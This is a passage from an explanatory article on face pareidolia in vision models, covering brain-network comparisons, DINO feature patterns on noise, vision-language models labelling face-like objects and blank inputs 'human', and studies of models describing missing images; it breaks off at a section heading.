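The researchers tested which network's responses most resembled those of the human brain, using Wardle and colleagues' magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of 22 people looking at real faces, illusory faces and matched objects. A network's units and MEG sensors measure different things, so the researchers could not compare their readings directly. They used representational similarity analysis, which measures how much the responses to each pair of pictures differ within the network and within the brain, then compares the two sets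 of differences.

For each pair of pictures, the program calculates how different the two patterns of activity are. Here is an example with three pictures and invented distances:

| Pair of pictures | Brain | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real face and face-like pepper | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Real face and ordinary pepper | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Face-like pepper and ordinary pepper | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

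The program then ranks the pairs by distance and correlates the rankings. Network A puts the pairs in the same order as the brain, so its correlation is 1, even though all its distances are smaller. Network B treats the two peppers as nearly identical, which changes the order and lowers the correlation to 0.5. The real comparison used 96 pictures, which make 4,560 pairs. The researchers repeated it for every five milliseconds of the recordings.

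### Which network came closest to people?

Each network matched the brain best about 240 milliseconds after a picture appeared:

| What the network learned to do | Answers for faces | Answers for objects | Peak correlation with the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorise objects | None | 423 categories | 0.14 |
| Identify faces and categorise objects | 1,714 people | 423 categories | 0.13 |
| Detect faces and categorise objects | "Face" | 423 categories | 0.13 |
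| Identify faces | 1,714 people | None | 0.08 |
| Identify faces and detect objects | 1,714 people | "Object" | 0.07 |

All the correlations are low, partly because MEG recordings from one person are noisy, but they are useful for comparing networks. The three networks that had to tell objects apart had clearly higher correlations than the two that did not. Training on pictures of objects was not enough to produce this difference, since the network in the last row trained on the same pictures as the networks in the second and third rows.

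Training a network to identify people made no difference to how closely it matched human brain responses, contrary to what Gupta and Dobs had expected. In their summary for general readers, they nevertheless write that only the network trained on both face identification and object categorisation aligned with those responses. Their correlations do not support this. They also tested only one network of each kind, so the gap between correlations of 0.13 and 0.14 is not evidence of a real difference.

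The correlations cover all 96 pictures, so a network could also score well by matching the distances among real faces or among ordinary objects. To isolate the illusory faces, the researchers compared brain responses with two idealised patterns, one in which illusory faces resemble real faces and not objects, and another in which they resemble objects and not real faces.

The brain's response most resembled the face-like pattern at 165 milliseconds, with a correlation of 0.08. It most resembled the object-like pattern at 255 milliseconds, with a correlation of 0.20, and from 130 milliseconds onward it resembled this pattern more than the face-like one. Even during the early reaction, then, the brain's response to a face-like pepper was more like its response to an ordinary pepper than its response to a face.

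The same comparison, made layer by layer, supports the original idea better. In the network that identified faces and categorised objects, illusory faces became more like real faces in the deeper layers, where the correlation with the face-like pattern reached 0.25. From the fifth of the 15 layers onward, though, they were more like objects than faces, and the correlation with the object-like pattern peaked at 0.36. The balance in the brain is roughly the same. In the network that only categorised objects, the correlation peaked at 0.31 for the face-like pattern and 0.43 for the object-like pattern, but the object-like correlation was higher only near the end of the network. The network that only identified faces clearly separated illusory faces from real ones. Its correlation with the face-like pattern stayed below 0.12, while its correlation with the object-like pattern reached 0.58.

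That last result makes sense, because a network trained only to tell people apart learns the small details that distinguish human faces, and a pepper lacks those details.

Object categorisation helped here, whereas ordinary ImageNet training had weakened the face-selective units in AlexNet. These results are compatible because the two experiments measure different things. A network that is poor at separating real faces from everything else could easily place a face-like pepper near a face.

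When Gupta and Dobs evened out differences in brightness and contrast between the pictures, the similarity between illusory and real faces fell substantially, while the similarity between illusory faces and objects persisted. Some of the apparent response to faces in all five networks may therefore have been a response to lighting and contrast that the face pictures happened to share.

### What the networks used as evidence for a face

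To find out which features mattered, the researchers replaced each network's last layer with one that had two outputs, "face" and "object". They then covered one small area of an illusory face at a time and recorded how the scores changed. If covering the "eyes" lowered the face score, the eyes had counted as evidence for a face.

The table gives the share of pixels in the eye and mouth areas that favoured each answer:

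| What the network had learned | Eyes, for "face" | Eyes, for "object" | Mouth, for "face" | Mouth, for "object" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify faces, categorise objects | 0.72 | Much lower | 0.67 | Much lower |
| Categorise objects | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Detect faces, categorise objects | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Identify faces | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Identify faces, detect objects | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

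Only the network that both identified faces and categorised objects relied on the eyes in particular. Gupta and Dobs consider this the most human-like result, because earlier research found that people also rely most on the eyes when they see illusory faces. They did not test people themselves. Their claim that only this network used face-like features is a little too strong, since three of the others used the mouth.

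The method counts a pixel even if it favoured an answer only slightly, so a high share of pixels does not mean a large effect. The program can also map the evidence for "face" when the network's answer is "object", so the table does not show how often any network wrongly answered "face".

Sharma and colleagues found that eye-like parts drove the responses of face cells in monkeys, whereas people needed the whole arrangement. Relying on the eyes may therefore not be especially human. Covering the eyes also disrupts the arrangement, so this experiment doesn't show whether the network had used the eyes or the arrangement. Testing the network on shuffled pictures could have separated the two.

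A larger comparison of training tasks suggests that several kinds can produce human-like responses to real faces. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six networks of one design with the judgments of 864 people, who rated how different the two faces in each pair looked. Networks often make the same predictions for randomly chosen faces, so the researchers also searched for pairs on which the networks disagreed. The networks that best matched people were trained to identify faces, to classify objects, or to work backwards from a picture to the scene that produced it. The study did not include illusory faces, but its method would suit them. Pictures chosen because the five VGG16 networks disagree on them would be a much harder test than the 32 illusory faces that happened to be available.

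### Do animal faces and object categories compete as explanations?

The animal explanation and the one based on learning faces and objects together conflict, at least in emphasis, as accounts of human evolution. The findings about networks are compatible, because the two teams changed different things and measured different results. Hamilton and colleagues counted the boxes that a trained detector drew in the right places, while Gupta and Dobs measured distances between a network's internal representations of pictures.

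Many ImageNet categories are animals, so a network that learns to categorise ImageNet pictures probably learns a good deal about animal faces. If the 423 categories included many animals, some of the benefit attributed to object categorisation could come from learning to recognise animals.

The network trained to identify faces and detect objects had the worst match to the brain. Its training images would have included the same animals, but all of them were labelled "object", as were the teapots and buses. In the detector experiment, by contrast, animal faces were labelled as faces, and the network then found many more faces in objects. Both results fit the view that what a network learns to do with animal pictures matters more than whether they appear in its training data. A direct test would be to retrain the VGG16 networks without any animal categories. If the match to the brain stayed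 the same, animals would not be needed to explain it.

### How far people and detectors agree

People often disagree about whether a picture contains an illusory face, but both explanations treat the face as either present or absent. Villani and Maiello (2026) measured this disagreement in *The strength of face pareidolia varies across images*. They took 75 pictures from Faces in Things, 25 from each of the three difficulty levels, and added 25 control pictures. Seven people looked for a face in each picture, marked where it was and rated how face-like it seemed.

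People found fewer of the faces labelled hard, took longer over them and gave them lower ratings. This supports the collection's difficulty labels, which came from one annotator. Any two people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.70, so about half of the variation in one person's ratings was shared with another's. Some people consistently gave higher ratings than others. These differences had a correlation of 0.95 between two halves of the data, though that figure is imprecise with seven people.

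Villani and Maiello gave the same pictures to two RetinaFace detectors, whose confidence also fell from easy faces to hard ones. But the researchers had first trained both detectors on illusory faces from the same collection. The result shows that some illusory faces can be harder than others for a detector trained on them, much as they are for people. It doesn't show that the same holds for a detector trained only on human faces. Following the same trend across three levels of difficulty is also a looser agreement than giving similar scores to individual pictures, which the figure of 0.70 measures for people.

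### Patterns that a network adds to white noise

A face-like pepper has parts that resemble eyes, but white noise, in which every pixel is random, has no objects or layout, so any large pattern in a network's response to it must come from the network. Lin and colleagues used white noise to test vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into small square patches and calculate a list of numbers, called features, for each. They studied DINO and its successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which are self-supervised (they learn from pictures without labels).

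The researchers gave each network a noise picture and looked for the combinations of features, which they call directions, that varied most from patch to patch. Each patch has a value along each direction, and for any one direction these values form a map of the picture. If the network were only passing on the noise, neighbouring patches would have unrelated values.

To check this, the team used a statistic called Moran's I. If c is a patch's value, measured from the average of the map, then

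I = (N/W) · (sum of cₐ·c_b over neighbouring patches) / (sum of cₐ² over all patches)

N is the number of patches, and W is the number of neighbouring pairs, counted in both orders. Suppose a row of four patches has the values 1, 1, −1, −1. Multiplying the neighbouring values gives 1, −1 and 1, which add up to 1, or 2 in both orders. So I = (4/6) · (2/4), or about 0.33. For the values 1, −1, 1, −1, I is −1. If the values were in random order, I would average −0.33 in a row this short, but on a grid of hundreds of patches the random average is almost zero, and smooth maps have an I close to 1.

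Lin and colleagues counted a direction as coherent if its Moran's I was at least three standard deviations above the random average. For DINOv3-B, the medium-sized DINOv3, that threshold is about 0.11. The model's six strongest directions scored between 0.96 and 1.00, and their maps were smooth waves across the picture. In DINOv2-B the maps mixed gradients with grid-like patterns, and in the original DINO they were faint gradients.

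None of these is a face, and the researchers did not have the networks identify faces or any other objects. They use "pareidolia" for structure that the network imposes on its own features, by analogy with people who see something meaningful in noise. This differs from a detector drawing a face box on noise, or a vision-language model outputting "human" without evidence in the image.

### How much of the response is the same every time

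A coherent map could still be a response to one particular noise picture. The researchers therefore gave each network eight noise pictures and measured how much of the response recurred. Their "pareidolia index" is

κ = (A · B) / E

A is the average response to four of the pictures, B is the average response to the other four, and E is the average squared size of a single response. Multiplying A by B, number by number, and adding the results keeps what A and B share, while the parts that depend on the particular noise tend to cancel out. If the shared part of a response has a squared size of 9 and the part that changes with the noise has a squared size of 1, κ is about 9/10.

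In the networks' last layer, κ averaged 0.22 for DINO, 0.76 for DINOv2 and 0.95 for DINOv3. DINOv3 therefore responds almost identically to different noise pictures.

The imposed pattern also affects the features of real photographs. Across 500 photographs, the coherent directions in DINOv2-B were 8% of all directions and accounted for 53% of the variance, the total amount by which features differ between patches. In DINOv3-B, 2% of the directions accounted for 65%.

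This causes trouble for programs that find objects by grouping patches with similar features. These programs work when two patches of the same dog have more similar features than a patch of dog and a patch of grass. But if 65% of the variance belongs to a pattern that the network adds to everything, the program largely groups patches by that pattern. When Lin and colleagues ran such a program on 50 noise pictures with DINOv3-B, it drew the same box, covering half the picture, on all 50.

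### Correcting the pattern

Because the pattern comes from the network, the researchers could measure it once on a noise picture and then reduce it in every photograph without training the network further. For each coherent direction, they multiplied a patch's value by √(m/λ), where λ is the variance of that direction on noise and m is the median variance of the remaining directions. If a direction has 100 times the median variance, its values are multiplied by 0.1.

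On COCO20K, a collection of everyday photographs, the correction raised the program's score with DINOv3-B from 27.0% to 58.7%, about the same as the 59.0% it reached with the older DINO-B. The score measures how often the program's box overlapped a real object with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. In a similar test on another collection, reducing the same number of randomly chosen directions made no real difference, so the gain depended on which directions were reduced.

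The features contained the information about objects even before the correction. A classifier trained on DINOv3-B's features was equally accurate with and without the correction, presumably because it had learned to ignore the pattern. The simple grouping program is not trained and treats every direction in the features alike.

In another experiment, the researchers added DINOv3-B's pattern to the features of DINO-B. When the pattern accounted for about as much of the variance as it does in DINOv3-B, object finding dropped to DINOv3-B's level. It dropped just as much when they shuffled the pattern's values among the patches, which destroyed the waves. So the drop depends on how much of the variance the pattern takes up, and hardly at all on the pattern's shape. This is another reason not to think the network sees something in the noise and is misled by it.

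### Why some networks keep the pattern

DINO learns to produce similar overall outputs for different crops of the same photograph. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also learn to predict the features of hidden patches from the rest of the picture.

A strong recurring pattern forms in the middle layers of all these networks. It mostly fades by the last layer in DINO but stays in the networks with the patch-level task. Lin and colleagues found the same division among 24 self-supervised networks, where κ was between 0.48 and 0.96 with a patch-level task and between 0.08 and 0.24 without one.

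Published networks differ in many other ways, so the team also trained two small networks that differed only in whether they had the patch-level task. Within ten passes through the training pictures, the network with the task had a much stronger pattern, and the gap never closed. At the end of training, it was 5.6 percentage points worse at finding objects but classified pictures more accurately (69.7% against 66.3%). The researchers then continued training a published network that already had the pattern, but without the patch-level task, and the pattern weakened. These experiments are good evidence that the task keeps the pattern strong.

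The results are weaker evidence about why training has this effect. The researchers suggest that a network trained to guess what is in hidden patches of an image learns strong expectations, and that noise exposes those expectations because nothing in it contradicts them. They compare this with theories that people see faces in noise when their expectations outweigh the visual evidence.

The pattern could also be mainly a record of position. A patch's content differs in each noise picture, so the part of the response that recurs on all of them must depend on where the patch is. Information about position would help a network that has to fill in a missing patch. An existing method, RASA, removes the directions that best predict a patch's position, and it raised DINOv3-B's score on COCO20K only to 39.6%. That is some evidence against position as the whole explanation, but RASA targets values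 that rise or fall steadily across the picture, so it could miss much of a pattern made of waves.

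## When vision-language models call a face-like object human

Users don't see the patterns that Lin and colleagues found in white noise, because those patterns stay inside a network's features. A vision-language model turns its features into an answer, and some models answer "human" about a face-like object, or even about a patch of plain colour. Chen and colleagues tested whether the face-like part of a picture causes that answer. They found that it can, but some models answer "human" at least as often without it.

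### Four versions of each picture

Three of the six models in the comparison (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM) generate written answers. Two are versions of CLIP, the smaller ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14, which match a picture to written descriptions. The sixth, ViT-B/16, is an ImageNet classifier that works without language.

Each model had to put a picture into one of five categories: human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. The three models that generate text received the list and had to reply with one category from it. For CLIP, the researchers took the category whose description best matched the picture. ViT-B/16 doesn't process text, so they averaged its outputs for the labelled pictures in each category, excluding the picture being tested, and chose the category whose average was closest to the output for that picture.

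The main comparison used 400 photographs from Faces in Things, the collection that Hamilton and colleagues built. The annotator had described the face in each of them as something other than human, so the answer "human" always disagreed with the label. The researchers made four inputs from each photograph:

1. The region is the face-like part, cut out along the annotator's box.
2. The background is a square from elsewhere in the same photograph that overlaps no labelled face.
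3. The shuffled version is the region cut into an 8 by 8 grid, with the 64 tiles in random order.
4. The average-colour version is the region filled with its mean colour.

The last three are control images. The background keeps the photograph's lighting and general style but leaves out the face-like part. Shuffling keeps the colours and smallest details but destroys the layout, and the average-colour version keeps only a single colour.

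A background with a real person in it would spoil the comparison. YOLOv8 had flagged 26 backgrounds as containing a person, but excluding them changed no model's result for backgrounds by more than 1.7 percentage points.

The Human rate, H, is the share of images for which a model chooses "human". To find out how much of it depends on the face-like pattern, Chen and colleagues subtracted the rate for a control from the rate for the region:

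D = H(region) − H(control)

If the face-like pattern leads a model to answer "human", D should be positive. If D is close to zero, the model gives that answer about as often without the pattern. A negative D means removing the pattern made "human" more common.

### What the controls revealed

The researchers worded the categories in three ways. One wording gave only their names. Another, which serves as the reference, added a short definition to each, such as "a human face" for human and "none of the above" for other. The last widened "human" to include human-like face patterns and "animal" to include animal-like ones. With the reference wording, the Human rates were:

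| Model | Region | Background | Shuffled | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 44% | 51% | 87% | 87% |
| ViT-B/16 | 5% | 9% | 9% | 1% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL called a similar share of the regions human, so without controls they would have looked equally prone to seeing faces in things. But something in the face-like regions was leading LLaVA-1.5 to answer "human". It gave that answer for 59% of the regions and 25% of the shuffled regions, a difference of 34 percentage points. When the researchers resampled the photographs 2,000 times to see how much chance could change this difference, 95% of the results fell between 28 and 40 points. LLaVA-1.5 called the backgrounds human even less often, a difference of 47 points from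 the regions.

Qwen2-VL scored almost exactly the same on the objects as on the backgrounds, and it called every patch of plain colour human. Its 51% therefore isn't evidence that it saw faces in the objects.

CLIP ViT-B/32 called 19% of the intact regions human and 86% of the shuffled ones, a difference of −67 points. The rate for intact regions alone would make the model seem fairly resistant to illusory faces. However, it called shuffled objects human more often than it did real human faces. Of 500 photographs of real faces, it labeled only 71% "human" and most of the rest "alien".

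A small difference can still mean that a model is selective. SmolVLM called only 19 of the 400 regions human, so its difference cannot exceed 5 points. It called only one of the backgrounds human, so nearly all of its "human" answers depended on the region. Across the whole collection, it put 14% of the regions into any of the four face categories, compared with 81% for LLaVA-1.5 and 88% for Qwen2-VL. It still called 93% of real faces human, which makes it the closest of the six models to what a program that looks for people would need.

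The +34 for LLaVA-1.5 doesn't prove that the model responds to the arrangement of a face, because shuffling an 8 by 8 grid breaks up many of the parts as well as the layout. The grid cuts through any eye wider than an eighth of the region, whereas Sharma and colleagues cut their pictures into quarters, which left most eyes and mouths whole. LLaVA-1.5 might be responding only to a round, dark, eye-like shape in one piece.

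### Objects that look like cartoons or animals

Smileys and totem-pole figures were not among the test pictures, but some of the labels come close. The cartoon category includes emoji, and many of the beings on totem poles are animals. Chen and colleagues ran the reference wording on all 4,522 labelled regions and reported the Human rate for each kind of face that the annotator had seen:

| Model | Human-like | Animal-like | Cartoon-like | Alien-like |
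|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 72% | 45% | 53% | 70% |
| Qwen2-VL | 75% | 46% | 49% | 65% |
| SmolVLM | 18% | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27% | 9% | 21% | 16% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68% | 34% | 44% | 56% |
| ViT-B/16 | 16% | 6% | 3% | 7% |

LLaVA-1.5 called about half of the cartoon-like faces human and slightly fewer of the animal-like ones. The pictures show things that reminded one person of a cartoon or an animal, such as a household object with two knobs, so these rates don't measure the model's errors on smileys and carved ravens. A printed smiley has much cleaner lines and is far more familiar, and a carved raven has eyes that somebody made to look like eyes. Either difference could raise or lower the rate. The published control results also combine all the non-human categories, so we don't know whether LLaVA-1.5's +34 holds for cartoon-like faces alone.

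Every model answered "human" more often for the human-like faces than for the rest. The gap ranged from 12 points for ViT-B/16 to 24 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's large gap is surprising because, on average, it answered "human" no more often for the non-human regions than for pieces of background. Its answers evidently depend on the picture to some extent. It may answer "human" by default unless it recognises something else, which would happen more often with an object that looks like a dog than with one that looks like a man. The human-like photographs could also differ from the others in ways unrelated to the faces.

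### How the wording changes the answer

Changing the category descriptions moved some models' Human rates by more than 80 points, with the pictures left exactly as they were. The table gives the rates for the same 400 photographs:

| Model and input | Names only | With definitions | "Human-like" included |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, region | 11% | 59% | 96% |
| LLaVA-1.5, background | 17% | 12% | 99.5% |
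| Qwen2-VL, region | 9% | 51% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL, background | 9% | 52% | 86% |
| SmolVLM, region | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| SmolVLM, background | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, region | 59% | 44% | 17% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, background | 25% | 51% | 11% |

Part of this is reasonable, because the wordings mean different things. "Human" alone suggests a person, and an outlet is not a person. "A human face" fits an object with two eyes and a mouth better. "A human-like face pattern" is a fair description of an illusory face, so a model that chose it for 96% of the regions could be giving the answer most people would accept.

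The results for backgrounds rule out that generous reading for LLaVA-1.5. With the widest definition, it chose the human category for 398 of 400 background squares too, and for every shuffled region and every patch of plain colour, so its answer gives no information about the picture. With names only, it chose "human" slightly more often for backgrounds than for regions. The face-like region had a strong effect with only one of the three wordings, so the finding applies to LLaVA-1.5 when it is asked that particular question.

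Of the 3,408 non-human regions in the full collection, LLaVA-1.5 called 1,912 human with the reference wording. With the widest definition, all of these stayed human and another 1,409 changed to human, nearly all from "other" and "cartoon".

CLIP ViT-L/14 moved in the opposite direction, falling from 59% to 17% on the regions as the definitions grew longer. It looks far more likely than LLaVA-1.5 to label objects human when given only names, but far less likely when given the widest definition. A ranking of models on this task therefore depends on which question the researchers choose. SmolVLM was the exception and hardly changed.

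### Why CLIP has trouble with "none of the above"

CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, p, and a description into another list, t. It then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, using the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (p · t) / (|p| |t|)

The program computes this for every category and picks the highest. As with the ImageNet classifiers, the winner only has to beat the alternatives. A person reads "none of the above" as an instruction for when nothing else fits. To CLIP, it is one more piece of text with a list of numbers of its own, and few pictures on the web would have had that caption. Here is how a blurred grey patch might fare, with invented similarities:

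| Description | Similarity | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "a human face" | 0.21 | Human |
| "an animal face" | 0.19 | Animal |
| "none of the above" | 0.17 | Other |
| "a texture or pattern that is not a face" | 0.24 | Other |

The patch counts as human without the last line, but as other once "other" has a description of something the patch resembles.

Chen and colleagues tried this with four descriptions per category, averaged into one list of numbers. The descriptions of "other" now included textures and household objects without faces. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the Human rate on shuffled regions dropped from 86% to 22%, and 63% were classified as "other". The Human rate dropped from 31% to zero on plain colour and rose from 19% to 36% on intact regions. The new descriptions therefore reversed the difference between intact and shuffled regions, from −67 to +14 points for this model and from −43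 to +16 for ViT-L/14.

A plain negation did not work. When the researchers described "other" only as "not a face", ViT-B/32 called 86% of the colour patches human.

The four-description test doesn't isolate the effect of the word "other", because the researchers also rewrote the remaining categories. The new descriptions of "human" mentioned face illusions and "two eyes and a mouth forming a face", which could explain why more of the intact regions were classified as human. But a better description of a human face would not by itself move shuffled tiles and grey patches to "other", so the concrete alternatives are the likelier cause of that part of the change.

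Shuffling also creates 64 small squares with sharp edges, and CLIP might have been responding to the grid. To check, the researchers also tested two controls without tiles, heavy blurring and phase scrambling. Phase scrambling keeps the strength of every wave of light and dark in a picture but shifts the waves at random, leaving a cloudy texture. With the reference wording, the two versions of CLIP called between 84% and 98% of these images human, so tile edges can't be the main explanation. Edges do seem to have some effect, since drawing a grid over an intact region raised ViT-B/32's rate from 19% to 72%.

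Even with four better descriptions per category, ViT-L/14 still called 58% of the phase-scrambled images human, compared with 36% of the intact regions.

CLIP's text representations are also biased toward human faces. Chen and colleagues compared the phrase "a face" with the five reference descriptions, using only CLIP's text encoder. In both versions, "a face" was closest to "a human face", with a similarity of 0.915 in ViT-L/14, compared with 0.869 for "an animal face". Even "a face in an object" was closest to "a human face". CLIP has learned ordinary usage correctly, since people who write captions usually mean a human face when they write "face", but that association makes "human" the likely answer for anything that resembles a face.

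### What the first version of the study concluded

The paper's conclusions have changed a good deal since it first appeared in March 2026. An early version, *When Visual Evidence is Ambiguous*, compared the two CLIPs, LLaVA-1.5 and ViT-B/16 with the detectors RetinaFace and YOLOv8. It included no backgrounds, shuffled regions or colour patches for comparison with the vision-language models' answers. It mainly found that these models tended to classify ambiguous pictures as human, with LLaVA-1.5 calling 73% of the non-human faces human. The researchers named this semantic overactivation and attributed it to training on language together with pictures, since ViT-B/16 did not show it.

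The later tests undercut that general claim. SmolVLM also learned from language and pictures, yet it almost never answered "human". Qwen2-VL and CLIP often answered "human", but they did so at least as often for some of the controls, so an overactive response to face-like patterns doesn't explain their rates. LLaVA-1.5's 73% also depended on the wording of the prompt, which alone could move its rate from 11% to 96%.

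The early version also reported that the larger CLIP shifted some answers away from "human", and inferred that size reduces the bias but does not remove it. With the later reference wording, the larger CLIP labeled 45% of all the non-human regions human, and the smaller one 15%. With four descriptions per category, the two models were nearly equal on the 400 photographs. Comparing two models gives little evidence about the effect of size, and here even the direction of the difference depends on the text descriptions used.

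Another early conclusion was that a model can be certain and badly wrong. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy. If pᵢ is the probability that a model gives to category i, then

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one category has all the probability and ln 5, or about 1.61, when all five are equal. LLaVA-1.5 had an entropy near zero and the highest Human rate, while ViT-B/16 had high entropy and a low Human rate. But LLaVA-1.5 had to reply with a single word, and the program then gave that word's category nearly all the probability. Its entropy would have been close to zero even if two categories had been almost equally likely for every picture. The warning about confidence may be right, and the softmax scores of the ImageNet networks support it, but this measurement adds little evidence.

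The early version also found that CLIP called objects human more often when the annotator had seen a frightened, angry or sad face in them than when the annotator had seen a happy one. That result needs the same kind of check, because objects that look angry may share colours or shapes that push CLIP towards "human" even in a shuffled picture.

### Pictures that only resemble an illusion

All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and has 7 billion parameters, the version of Qwen2-VL tested has 2 billion, and OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. A search found no test that ran the same controls on models from late 2026, though one may exist. Researchers have tested larger models on two related problems, familiar-looking illusions and missing pictures.

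Photographs of outlets that seem to grin are a well-known joke online. A model may have been trained on many of them with captions about faces, so it could give the expected answer by recognising this type of picture. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the Faces in Things pictures could have been in their models' training data.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested for that kind of shortcut with ten well-known optical illusions. They included the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal, and the Müller-Lyer arrows, whose equal shafts look unequal because the arrowheads point different ways. For each illusion, he made a look-alike without the trick, such as a drawing of an ordinary duck or arrows with shafts of obviously different lengths. He also made simpler control pictures to check that a model could answer the basic question.

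Ullman tested eight models on the pictures, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro. He scored each answer 1 if it was one a person would give and 0 otherwise. For a real illusion, he accepted either the mistaken impression or a statement that the picture was an illusion. A model that always gave the same answer would average about 0.5, because it would pass some sets of pictures by luck and fail others.

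GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro did well on the real illusions, but they also labeled most of the look-alikes as illusions. This amounts to treating two plainly unequal lines as equal lines that only look unequal. They also misclassified some of the simple controls as illusions, which Ullman had not expected. The other five models, including LLaVA-1.5, gave mixed answers and did poorly throughout.

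The wording of the question mattered here as well. When Ullman began it with "In the following visual illusion", the three leading models reported all or nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions. The phrase was false, so those answers came at least partly from the user's wording. Without the phrase, the question didn't mention an illusion, so the models' mistakes must have come from how they handled the picture.

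Ullman concludes that the models were probably matching each picture to similar ones from training. If so, their correct answers on the real illusions are not evidence that they experience the illusion or work out what is odd about it. Ten illusions are a small sample, and newer versions of all three leading models have come out since December 2024. The design would suit illusory faces well. Researchers could move an outlet's slots until people no longer saw a face. This would be a much closer control than a shuffled outlet, because the image would still be an undamaged photograph of an outlet.

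### Answers with no picture at all

Qwen2-VL's 100% result for plain colour led Chen and colleagues to test it with no picture. Given only the reference wording, it answered "human", even when they moved "human" from the top of the list to the bottom, so the word's position didn't explain the answer. When they gave it only the category names instead, it chose whichever came last.

The models were then asked for a description in a few words. When shown 20 patches of plain colour, Qwen2-VL described a person every time and never mentioned the colour. It typically described a person standing in a room with a white wall and a window, and it gave the same description when there was no picture. LLaVA-1.5 described most of the patches as walls of a certain colour, and SmolVLM correctly called them solid colours.

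So Qwen2-VL answers "human" by default, at least when a picture gives it no useful information. The default weakens somewhat when the picture contains more. When the model was asked to describe shuffled regions, it mostly wrote about mosaics and patterns, and mentioned a person or face in only one of 20. Yet it put 59% of shuffled regions in the human category when it had to choose from the list, so the list seems to bring back the default answer.

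Larger models also describe pictures that nobody has given them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about pictures, such as what a handwritten note says or which bird a photograph shows, without supplying the pictures. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro to estimate how many people were in a crowd, it answered ninety-eight. When they asked what an object in the sky was, one model named Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon, and each described the object's appearance.

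The researchers call an answer a mirage if it describes the missing picture without expressing any doubt. They used GPT-5 to check each answer for doubt or a mention that the picture was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

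Mirages were less common in the companies' chat products than when the researchers queried the models directly through a programming interface. The researchers suspect that the products include safeguards. Writing "Number of attachments: 1" above the question brought the mirages back. Like Ullman's phrase, that line gives the model false information, so the higher rate partly reflects how much a model relies on what the user tells it. The original 200 questions contained no such line, although a question about "this crowd" implies there is a crowd to look at.

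Answers of this kind can even be right. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without the images (456 questions) and 61.5% with them. Asadi and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to get a "mirage score" of 71%. Across six sets of questions, the four models they scored averaged 70 to 80%. The score makes the problem look somewhat bigger than it is, because random guessing among five options already gets about 20% right. Subtracting those 20 points from both figures lowers GPT-5.1's score to below 60%.

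The text of the questions contains many clues to the answers. The team trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not seen, it outperformed the large vision-language models and beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average.

GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the picture was missing and asked it to guess. They infer that a model uses different information when it answers as if a picture were there. They did not look inside the models to confirm this, and a model told to guess may simply be more cautious.

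These results come from tests with missing pictures, and the researchers don't claim that models ignore the pictures they do receive. A model that describes a crowd when it receives no picture might still describe a photo of an outlet well. But a question can also suggest an answer when the picture shows a face-like object. "What kind of face is this?" implies that there is a face, and a model's reply may depend more on that wording than on the outlet's slots. Asadi and colleagues recommend that testers always measure how much performance changes when they remove the picture. Chen and colleagues' region-minus-control difference applies the same reasoning to part of a picture.

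### Teaching a model to decline

Developers can try to catch unsupported answers before a user sees them. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, measured mirage rates of 57 to 75% for 14 vision-language models on 19,004 samples. Their filter runs the picture and the question through a large version of CLIP and tracks, layer by layer, how well the picture's patches match the question. If the match is poor, the program withholds the answer. Used alone, the filter reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%.

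The filter sorts pictures into three groups (related to the question, unrelated, and blank or noise) and classifies 83.5% of them correctly. It might do little about illusory faces, because a few patches of an outlet may match a question about a face quite well. The two versions of CLIP that Chen and colleagues tested matched even shuffled tiles to "a human face".

The other option is to train the model. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a method that pairs each training question with its proper picture, a blank one, a wrong picture of the same kind and a wrong picture of a different kind. The model has to answer when shown the proper picture and decline when shown any of the others. Across ten models, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models stopped answering questions about blank pictures, and most of the remaining errors involved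 wrong pictures of the same kind. The trained models also declined some questions they should have answered.

A similar method might stop Qwen2-VL from describing a person in a patch of grey. An outlet is harder because the picture is valid, so declining to describe it would be wrong. The correct output is "outlet" or a statement that the outlet looks like a face, and the model's training would need to include examples with those answers.

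## Telling a picture or carving of a face from a person who is present

The right output for an object that looks like a face depends on what the program is for. "This outlet looks like a face" is a good answer for someone who asked about a photograph, but many programs have to act on what they detect. A museum's search program should return the carved face on a totem pole, but a door lock should stay shut when shown one.

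### What different uses need

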